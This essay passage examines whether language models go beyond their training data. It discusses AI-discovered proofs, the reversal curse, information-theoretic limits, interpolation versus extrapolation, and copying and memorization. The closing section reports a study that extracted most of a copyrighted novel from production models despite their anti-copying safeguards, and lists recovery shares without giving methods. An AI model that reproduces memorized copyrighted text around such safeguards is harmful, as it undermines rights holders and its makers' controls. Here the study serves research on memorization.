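In the part of its written reasoning that survives, the model observed that the best arrangements can always be built from algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations, although the equations might have an enormous degree. It then guessed that this degree was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and turned to number fields. A number field is a number system made by adding such solutions to the ordinary fractions. Erdős's grid corresponds to one of the simplest, made by adding the square root of −1, while the AI proof uses an infinite sequence of ever larger fields. Although the finished proof is not ampliative, the model's guess was, because nothing it had established by then guaranteed that large fields would help.

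Some of the model's guesses were poor, and they made the proof more complicated but no less valid. The model built its fields in a way that Alon and colleagues found slightly harder to work with than an obvious alternative. They could not tell why, but one line of the model's reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with the alternative. The model also used many prime numbers where one would have been enough, as Will Sawin noticed after reading the proof.

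Analogies between distant subjects are another source of guesses, and Pólya devoted much of the book to them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from dynamical systems theory. Sauer found it, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had already published the trick, but no axiom shows which problems it will solve.

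The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on analogy. Mathematicians have long had proofs of a counterpart in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In one of these, Sergei Stepanov counts some zeros several times, and it was hard to see what could replace this repeated counting for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where something similar seemed possible. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated counting with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, with a chain of length √X for a sum running up to X. Like Euler's idea about the sine function, the suggestion needed a proof, and the Lean files now contain one.

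*LLMs for theory-building* offers a less flattering explanation of AI's success in mathematics, which is that models make many guesses and a checker rejects the bad ones. This is partly true. In one AI proof search, all 650 first-round ideas failed, and the system used most of its 31 million output tokens looking for a workable route. The same essay quotes Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, suggesting that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians", though Tsimerman added that this was not yet reliably true.

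But checking can only select from the guesses that a model makes. Almost no sequence of tokens is a useful step in a proof, so a system that guessed blindly would never reach a long proof, however fast its checker was. The model's guesses must therefore be far better than chance on problems that nobody had solved, largely because of its training on earlier mathematics. This is evidence for the middle claim, that models have learned something that holds beyond the corpus. The evidence is how often the guesses succeed rather than the theorems themselves, which would be just as true if someone had found them by luck.

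### Consequences that models miss

All these theorems follow from the corpus, but no trained model holds the corpus's full deductive closure. The closure is infinite, and models miss even parts of it that people would find useful. Claude's predecessors had the same axioms but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model to get the 372 results, some of which were only special cases. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply reliably, although their corpora contained all the rules.

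Models have also missed consequences that are a single step away. In the original experiment on the reversal curse, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 had written the names and the descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no earlier text could supply the answers (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Each description fitted only one person, so it follows that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. But when the researchers gave a model the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

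The same failure appeared in a milder form with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The models could easily conclude that B is A when "A is B" was in the prompt, but failed when the statement was only in their training data.

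This happens largely because of how models learn. When a name comes before a description in a sentence, training adjusts the weights so that the name makes the description more probable, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name from the description. More data may not solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that most facts are rare, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens may state many of them in only one direction. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but with chosen phrases, such as names, left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

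*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* compared models with different training objectives. On one reversal task, Llama, trained to predict the next token, scored 0 percent, while GLM, trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80 percent. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. These are old models, and the results do not establish a limit on current ones, which can often write out a fact and then reason from it. But they show that a model's ability to state a consequence of its corpus depends on how it learned the premises as well as on whether the consequence follows.

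Other researchers have tried to bring models closer to the closure. Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues introduced Deductive Closure Training in 2024. A model starts from a few documents, generates further statements that they imply or contradict, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The researchers then find the most probable set of mutually consistent statements and train the model on it. With documents from a trusted source, this improved accuracy by 3 to 26 percent on tests that included the reversal curse data. Despite its name, some of what the method adds to the model is ampliative, because the model can wrongly classify one statement as implying another and the method selects statements by probability.

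The method also worked without outside documents. When the model wrote the starting documents itself, its accuracy at judging factual claims rose by 12 percent on one test, even though it had received no new facts.

### Can processing create information?

A theorem of information theory appears to rule out such improvements. The data processing inequality concerns some fact about the world W, data X that bear on it, and a result Y that someone computes from X without any other access to W. It states that

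I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If W is the state of the world, X the training corpus and Y a model's output, the output cannot carry more information about the world than the corpus does.

An example with a bag of beans shows what the inequality does and does not limit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the beans are all white or only half white, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the bag. Someone draws twenty beans, returning each and mixing before the next draw. A half-white bag gives twenty white beans only about once in a million tries, so the draws provide almost the whole bit. A program then prints "all white" if every bean drawn was white and "half white" otherwise. Its output carries exactly as much information about the bag as the draws did. If a fault swaps the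 two messages one time in ten, only about 0.53 bits remain, and no further processing of the message can restore the rest.

When the program prints "all white", its conclusion is ampliative, because a half-white bag could have produced the same draws. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much evidence an output can contain. The output can still be a claim that the evidence does not guarantee. Citing the inequality to show that language models cannot go beyond their data confuses information about something with a guarantee of it.

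The inequality also sets an upper limit, and a model may fall far below it. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has the information in its weights but cannot use it to answer the second question. Deductive Closure Training can improve the model's answers by making better use of the information it already has. Raising the limit requires another source of evidence, such as a search tool or a laboratory measurement. Reinforcement learning can provide one if people or experiments supply the ratings.

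The inequality doesn't help with mathematics. A theorem has probability 1 whether or not anyone has proved it, so by this measure a proof has no uncertainty to reduce. This is Hintikka's scandal again, and in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the assumption that observers have unlimited time to compute. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method fit in a short program, and someone with unlimited time could work out everything else from them. On the usual measures, AlphaZero therefore learned almost nothing, although it became superhuman at chess and its weights take up megabytes.

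They propose measuring information for an observer with a limited time T. Among all programs that run within that time and assign probabilities to the data X, take the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions, which is the cross-entropy loss in different units. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call this term the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to the observer. They call that program's length the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can find.

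Unlike Shannon's measure, both quantities can grow through computation alone. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit number into a million bits that look random. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible secret number, so the output contains at most 256 bits of Shannon information. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the output contains nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy for an observer who cannot try them all. Its epiplexity is close to zero, because it has no pattern that the observer could learn.

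To find cases with more structure, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Each model received a starting row of 64 cells and was trained to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Behavior | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
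|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating and easy to reverse | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

In all three cases, the final row follows deductively from the first. Only rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn, because its rows contain patterns that travel and collide in regular ways. A model without enough computing power to apply the rule 48 times can learn these regularities and use them as shortcuts. In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers let a model work through the intermediate rows. Once it had enough computing power, its measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed the shortcuts.

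This is a good reply to the claim that processing cannot create anything worth knowing. It also shows how either deduction or ampliative inference can answer the same question. A reasoner who has time to calculate the answer can deduce it. One who doesn't can generalize from earlier cases and risk being wrong, as a mathematician does when guessing which lemma will work.

Finzi and colleagues go further and write that without limits on computation there is "no essential gap between deduction and induction". An unlimited reasoner could test every possible explanation of the data, but its conclusions would still not be guaranteed to be true, as one of their own experiments shows. They ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells from the model and trained it to predict the result. The loss fell with more training but leveled off at one bit for each hidden cell,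 because the hidden cells had been set at random and no amount of computation could recover them from the visible ones.

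## Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

People who doubt that language models go beyond their training data often say that the models only interpolate. This suggests that an answer lying between known examples was already contained in those examples. Whether that is true depends on what "interpolate" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of interpolation

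In approximation theory, interpolation means choosing coefficients for a given set of functions so that their weighted sum passes through every data point (*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, 2025). Machine-learning researchers similarly say that a network is in the "interpolation regime" when its loss on the training data is zero. Statisticians long expected such networks to do badly on new cases, because a network flexible enough to fit every point can also fit the noise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how experiments overturned this expectation. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that networks able to fit random labels perfectly still generalized well when trained on real labels. Later experiments found "double descent", in which the error on new cases falls as networks get larger, rises around the size at which they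 first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

This meaning hardly applies to language models, which usually can't fit their corpus exactly because the same opening can continue in different ways, as in the earlier lawn example.

In the geometric sense, a prediction is an interpolation if the new case lies between the training cases. The next part defines "between" exactly.

In everyday speech, interpolation means blending known examples, as when someone calls a song a cross between two genres. People usually mean this when they say that language models interpolate, but it is too loose to test directly. The closest experiment, in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), gave six open models gradual mixtures of the internal vectors for two words. In about 20 percent of cases, some mixture produced an output that simple interpolation between the two words could not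 explain, so blending inputs does not always blend outputs.

### Convex and affine hulls

Suppose a gardener has measured how well a plant grows with 1 gram of fertilizer and with 5 grams, both times at 20 °C. Each trial is a point with two coordinates, dose and temperature. Other points are weighted sums of the known ones:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted sum of those points whose weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points it is usually a triangle. The affine hull also allows negative weights and weights above 1, as long as they still add up to 1. For two points it is the whole line through them, and for three points not in a line it is the whole plane through them.

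In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the two hulls to divide predictions into the three kinds named in the title, and coins the term "hyperpolation".

| New trial | Weights on the 1-gram and 5-gram trials | Ord's term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 grams at 20 °C | 0.5 and 0.5 | Interpolation (inside the convex hull) |
| 8 grams at 20 °C | −0.75 and 1.75 | Extrapolation (outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull) |
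| 3 grams at 25 °C | None | Hyperpolation (outside both hulls) |

Both known trials were at 20 °C, so any weights that add up to 1 give 20 °C again and cannot produce the trial at 25 °C. Ord distinguishes hyperpolation from extrapolation, but most researchers call everything outside the convex hull extrapolation.

Interpolation in this sense is still ampliative, because a set of points never entails the curve between them. The line and the curve in the earlier regression example pass through the same three points, but at x = 2.5 the line gives 5 and the curve gives 4.625. Another curve through the same points, y = 2x + 100(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), gives −32.5 there.

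Adding more points helps only if we also assume that the curve is smooth. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, never exceeds M in size, then a straight line between two points a distance h apart is wrong by at most about h²M/8. For y = x², M is 2, so with points one unit apart the error is at most 0.25. The points themselves don't limit M, so the limit is an added premise, like the assumption that at most one feature decides whether oatmeal is tasty.

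So even if language models did nothing but interpolate, the weak claim would still be true of them.

### Almost everything is outside the hull

With 100 random training points on a line, a new point from the same source has about a 98 percent chance of falling between the lowest and the highest. In many dimensions, the chance that it falls inside the convex hull of the training points is tiny. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and adding dimensions adds directions in which it can be extreme.

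Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, illustrate this with a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points that fall uniformly at random inside a ball. With d dimensions, the threshold is

N = 2^(d/2) / d

If there are fewer than N points, the probability that a new one lands inside their convex hull approaches 0 as d grows. N is about 1,100 for d = 30 and about 10¹³ for d = 100. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes the limit of large d. For d = 10, the formula gives about 3 points, whose hull is a flat triangle, and a random point in the ball lands in it with probability 0.

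Balestriero and colleagues' theorem also has the probability approaching 1 above the threshold, which seems too optimistic. In 100 dimensions, about 99.997 percent of a ball's volume is in the outer tenth of its radius, and the hull of 10¹³ random points hardly reaches that far. Interpolation would therefore take even more data, which strengthens their argument.

Besides random points in a ball, Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color pictures) and ImageNet (photographs). A trained image-recognition network, ResNet18, turned each image into 512 numbers, or features. The researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and calculated what share of the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

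| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet hull came from about a million training images, and 30 features are a small fraction of the 512. With all 512, practically every new image would be outside the hull. An untrained network gave similar figures for ImageNet (91, 30 and 3 percent), so training had not moved the images into a space where interpolation was possible.

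Networks like this one nevertheless recognize new images very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do, which seems right. A point inside the hull can also be strange. The pixel-by-pixel average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a truck is exactly halfway between the two, but it looks like neither a cat nor a truck.

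The usual reply is that natural data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Ord's example is the positions of all the world's mobile phones, which have three coordinates but stay close to the surface of the Earth. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and every phone were at ground level, each phone would be outside the convex hull of all the others, even in a packed stadium, because straight lines between phones run underground. Yet anyone would call a phone in the middle of the stadium surrounded. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that interpolation should mean prediction between known cases *along* the manifold. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions by deep networks are extrapolations by the convex-hull definition and close to interpolations by Chollet's.

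Chollet's definition fits what people have in mind better, but it is much harder to apply. Nobody knows the shape of the manifold of English text, so we can't check whether a given answer was on it, whereas anyone can compute whether a point is in a convex hull.

### From a curve to a ripple

It may seem impossible to say anything useful about a direction in which the data never vary. Ord shows that it can be done. Suppose scientists have measured a wavy curve along a line and found that it fits

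f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², and √(x² + y²) is the distance of the point (x, y) from the origin. Replacing 400 with y² gives

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)) = cos(r)

where r is that distance. This is a circular ripple, like the one that spreads when something falls into a pool, and the original curve is a slice through it 20 units from the center. The ripple is simpler than the slice because it needs no 400.

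The data do not entail the ripple. At x = 15, the scientists measured cos(25), or about 0.99. The ripple predicts cos(15), or about −0.76, at the point with the same x on the line through its center. Someone could also assume that the new direction makes no difference and copy each value across, which would give 0.99 there. Both surfaces fit every measurement. Ord prefers the ripple because it is simpler and explains the shape of the curve. He connects this reasoning with abduction. In another of his examples, someone sees a patch of lamplight on a wall, edged by a hyperbola, and infers the whole cone of light in the room.

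The examples work so well partly because the old and new directions are both directions in space, so a circular pattern makes sense. But the gardener's new direction is temperature, and a formula that treats grams and degrees as interchangeable is unlikely to be right. A learner also has to guess which direction is missing, and the possibilities are endless. Ord accepts that hyperpolation has no single correct method, but points out that interpolation doesn't have one either.

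Ord then used the idea to explain why AI systems seemed uncreative. On this account, they were good at mixing existing works and exaggerating their styles, but poor at hyperpolation. In art or science, hyperpolation means finding something good in a direction no earlier work had taken, and Ord's human examples include non-Euclidean geometry and Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*. One piece of evidence was that, in 2024, no general-purpose AI model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science.

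That evidence is now out of date, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But it's hard to say whether the proof refutes Ord's explanation, because nobody has assigned coordinates to mathematical ideas, and hyperpolation is still a metaphor when applied to them. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, for example, used number fields, which mathematicians already knew, on a problem where few would have looked for them. One person could call this a new direction and another a combination of old ones, and the definition of an affine hull would not settle the matter.

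Ord also describes an exception. Some systems turn a photograph into a short film, which requires predicting pixels at later times from pixels at a single time. This is hyperpolation, and the systems do it well. Ord attributes this to their training, in which each example paired a still image with what came next, so the systems learned to hyperpolate from many worked examples. Language models could learn in the same way, because their corpora contain many accounts of people inferring a broader theory from a narrow set of observations. A model that learns to predict those accounts may learn something about how to make such inferences.

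### Text as points in space

Ord remarks that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes far beyond the ideas in the Bible.

The simplest way to turn text into coordinates is one-hot coding. Each position in a string gets one coordinate for every possible token, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the others. Suppose the first position holds A or A′ and the second holds B or B′. A model has seen AB, A′B and A′B′, and the new string is AB′.

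| String | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A′B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A′B′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AB′ (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first and third rows and subtracting the second gives the fourth:

AB′ = AB + A′B′ − A′B

The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the new string is in the affine hull. It is not in the convex hull, which allows no negative weights. The new string has a 0 under A′, so any string with a 1 there would need a weight of 0. That leaves only AB, which is a different string. Producing AB′ is therefore extrapolation by Ord's definitions.

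Now let the three known strings be "ducks swim", "geese swim" and "geese fly". The equation gives "ducks fly", which is true. With "otters" in place of "ducks", it gives "otters fly", which is false. The coordinates are the same in both cases, so they don't show which conclusion is true or how hard it would be to find out.

The same holds for longer strings. With GPT-2's vocabulary, any string of ten tokens and the strings that differ from it in exactly one position form a set of 502,561 strings. The affine hull of this set contains all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, because a string with k changes equals the sum of the k strings that each have one of those changes, minus k − 1 times the original. But the convex hull of a set of strings contains no string outside the set. Every string is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and as Balestriero and colleagues note, each corner of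 a cube lies outside the convex hull of the others.

With a varied enough corpus, every new string of ten tokens is an extrapolation, whether it is a nursery rhyme with one word changed, a correct new law of physics or gibberish. Hyperpolation would need a token that had never occurred in that position. Adding a word to the start of a familiar sentence could achieve this by moving a rare word one place to the right. Adding a word is much easier than discovering a law of physics, so the geometric category does not measure difficulty.

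A language model soon converts one-hot vectors into learned ones, and whether an inference counts as interpolation, extrapolation or hyperpolation can depend on the coding. Freeborn describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to repeat even numbers, after which it gave nonsense for odd ones. Repeating 3 is interpolation on a number line, where 3 lies between 2 and 4, but hyperpolation in binary, where every even number ends in 0 and 3 ends in 1.

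Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured how much the coding matters. They listed about seven million arithmetic programs, each with at most six operations, such as addition or sine. Small transformers received 1,000 input–output pairs from a program and had to write a program that matched them. The researchers mapped the programs twice, once by what they compute and once by how they are written. On each map, they trained models on the central 80 percent and tested them both there and in the outer 20 percent.

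| Map | Solved inside the training region | Solved outside it |
|---|---|---|
| What the program computes | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| How the program is written | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The success rate was no lower outside the region on the first map but almost a third lower on the second, even though both maps cover the same programs. A claim that transformers can or cannot extrapolate is therefore incomplete without specifying the space. These models were tiny and had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps, so the percentages don't apply to current systems.

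### When the affine hull does matter

The affine hull can predict success if the coordinates match the way the data were generated. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) consider the AB′ problem for a classifier that has seen photographs of waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but never waterbirds on land. They prove that if the bird and the background make separate contributions to the image, which are added together in their model, then what the classifier learns from the three known combinations carries over to the fourth, and to any other combination in the affine hull, but no further. "Otters fly" goes wrong because the truth of a sentence is not a sum of separate contributions from its words.

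Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, came close to testing hyperpolation. They trained transformers on prompts that list example inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. Each output is a weighted sum of the input's features, and the weights differ between prompts, so the model has to infer them from the examples. In a simple version, the outputs depend only on the first feature in some training prompts and only on the second in others.

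A trained model also handles prompts whose outputs depend on a mixture of the two, although it has never seen one. With enough examples in the prompt, its error falls to the level of the random noise. But if the outputs depend on a third feature, which never mattered in training, more examples don't solve the problem. For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kwon and colleagues prove that the error levels off at

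q sin²(θ) + σ²

Here q is the number of dimensions the training tasks span, θ is the angle between the new tasks and that span, and σ² is the noise. A small six-layer GPT-2 behaved the same way.

Kwon and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a fundamental limitation of learning from a prompt. Nothing in the model's training depended on the third feature, so the model did best by ignoring it. A large language model, by contrast, has seen tasks that depend on a huge variety of features. The result does help to explain an earlier finding by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They trained transformers on tasks from one part of a sphere of possible tasks, and once that part was large enough, the transformers could do tasks from anywhere on the sphere. Even a small patch of a sphere has the whole surrounding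 space as its affine hull, so the models were extrapolating in Ord's sense and did not need to hyperpolate.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Some researchers use "extrapolation" to describe what language models do in general. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. They call this context-directed extrapolation. In their example, a prompt lists 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asks for 8 + 3. A model answers 12, following the rule in the examples, "add the numbers and then add 1". In ordinary text, the most likely continuation would be 11, so they conclude that the model is not just repeating the most common pattern.

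The two examples do not entail 12, because they also fit the rule "add the numbers and round up to the next multiple of five", which would give 15.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use "extrapolation" in its ordinary mathematical sense, estimating values outside the known range, but do not specify a space or a hull. They mainly argue that these abilities are predictable and controllable, and fall well short of advanced human reasoning. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved 35.6 percent of simple block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78 percent. GPT-4 solved none when the researchers replaced the usual words with unrelated ones and gave no example, which suggests that it relied heavily on familiar wording. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its failures cannot establish a limit on systems that have since proved famous conjectures.

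The account also needs an independent measure of what the training data support. Otherwise, anyone can attribute each success to relevant patterns in the data and each failure to their absence. One cited finding provides such a test. Models are worse at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens if those tokens are rare in the training data. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, propose judging models by how common the relevant patterns are in their training data, and using a theory of grammar to design the tests.

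### Howard's claim

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose work in 2018 helped establish pretraining for language models, said in an interview released in March 2026 that language models cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution, or can only do so badly. A case is in the distribution if it looks like it came from the process that produced the training data. Howard added that the distribution is so large, and allows so many combinations, that nobody yet knows how far interpolation within it can go. For example, he regards a C compiler that Claude wrote in Rust as an interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code.

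Howard bases this partly on experience of research, in which a model can be brilliant one moment and fail to grasp basic facts the next, and partly on mathematics. A curve fitted to data tends to go wildly wrong outside the range of the data, and Howard thinks language models do the same in more dimensions.

Rocha and colleagues support part of the mathematical argument. Networks built from a common type of unit, which outputs either zero or a straight-line function of its input, continue in straight lines far from their training data. If such a network learned y = x² from points between −1 and 4 and then continued with the curve's final slope of 8, it would predict 64 at x = 10 instead of 100. But *Into the danger zone* (2026) points out that networks in scientific applications often generalize much further from their training data than existing theory guarantees. Leaving the convex hull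 is also not enough to make predictions wildly wrong, since the networks that Balestriero and colleagues studied can recognize new photographs.

The results of Voigt and colleagues fit Howard's experience better. When they tested models on a different mix of programs from the one used in training, the programs the models solved were closer, on average, to training programs than the ones the models failed on. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as a fuzzy kind of retrieval. But the same pattern would appear if the models had learned general rules that became less reliable further from the training data, so it doesn't show that the models only blend examples.

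The main difficulty with Howard's claim is deciding what counts as outside the training distribution. If the distribution includes everything that someone could make by combining texts in the corpus, however abstractly, it is unclear what it excludes. Saying after a failure that the model must have left its distribution explains nothing unless the failure could have been predicted. A model may also fail because the user left out information it needed. Voigt et al. and Kwon et al. avoided the problem by fixing the boundary before testing, but nobody has managed to do this for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

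Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis eight months after the interview, partly by imitating an older proof, so Howard could call the result an interpolation between known methods. But if interpolation can settle a question open since 1859, saying that models only interpolate no longer implies that they can't do much.

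## Copying and recombining the training text

A language model may answer a new question correctly by copying the answer from its training text or piecing it together from several passages, without inferring anything. This is roughly what critics mean by calling models "stochastic parrots". If models copied all their correct answers, there would be no reason to accept the middle claim, which credits them with rules that hold beyond the training text. Recombination is harder to judge, because people also reason by putting known pieces together.

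### Counting new phrases

Researchers usually look for copying by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Suppose a corpus consists of "the lawn is wet" and "the meadow is green", and a model writes "the meadow is wet". All three two-word phrases in the model's sentence occur in the corpus, but the three-word phrase "meadow is wet" and the whole sentence do not. Longer phrases are more likely to be new in anyone's writing, so researchers have to compare the model's text with text by people.

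*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of such tests, called RAVEN, and applied them to GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model continued 1,000 passages from outside its training set, and the researchers compared the results with the real continuations. The models produced fewer new short phrases than the human text did, but more new phrases of over five words. In one model's output, 74 percent of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. Yet GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. The long copies tended to come from text that occurred many times in training. For example, all three Wikipedia models reproduced the same 100 words about the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest, and those words occur 56 times in their training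 set.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*) found the reverse in larger models. They generated text with Pythia, a 2023 family of models with up to 12 billion weights, and searched the Pile, the models' 334-billion-token training corpus, for phrases from that text.

| Models | Phrase length | New in model text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
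| Wikipedia models (RAVEN) | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| Wikipedia models (RAVEN) | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Pythia-12B | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Pythia-12B | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Pythia-12B | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and corpora may explain the reversal. The choice of human text probably matters too. Merrill and colleagues first compared Pythia's output with a part of the Pile held out from training, and Pythia looked more original than people for token runs of every length. But a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. RAVEN's human text came from the same collections as its training text, so duplicates may have made the older models look more original by comparison.

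Pythia models copied more when they were larger or set to favor probable tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, for example, cut the share of new ten-token phrases from 93 to 71 percent. Much of the copied text was boilerplate, such as software licenses. In Pythia's ordinary output, 99 percent of 100-token sequences were new, so that output is not a string of long quotations. Nobody outside the companies that build today's leading models can repeat the count for them, because their training corpora are not public.

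### How much a model can store

Copying could explain everything only if the weights had room for the corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much room there is. A text to which a model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record with that model's help. The researchers compared the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language:

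memorized bits = log₂(1 / p_reference) − log₂(1 / p_trained)

They count the result as zero if the trained model does worse than the reference. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. Subtracting the reference keeps general skills out of the total. For example, a model that can do arithmetic doesn't need to have memorized the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, even if it saw them in training.

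Morris and colleagues measured the maximum a model can memorize by training small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels.

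Even the highest of these figures is small next to a modern corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about a five-hundredth of a bit per token. Even compressed, the text would be far too large to fit. The weights could at most be a very lossy copy, like the "blurry JPEG" to which language models have been compared. When the researchers trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less about particular passages and learned more patterns that applied to new text.

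A model could still memorize any particular book within this limit. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, or very roughly 440,000 characters. If good compression needs about one bit per character, the whole novel would fit in about 120,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the 8 billion in the model.

### Books inside models

Some models have indeed memorized whole books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper describes how an earlier study recovered all of that novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four models that companies had deployed with safeguards against such copying. In their best runs, they recovered these shares of the same novel:

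| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The shares include only long, nearly verbatim passages. They don't rank the models fairly, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one. The novel is also not typical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 on models that their makers have since replaced, so the figures don't show how much a current model would reproduce.

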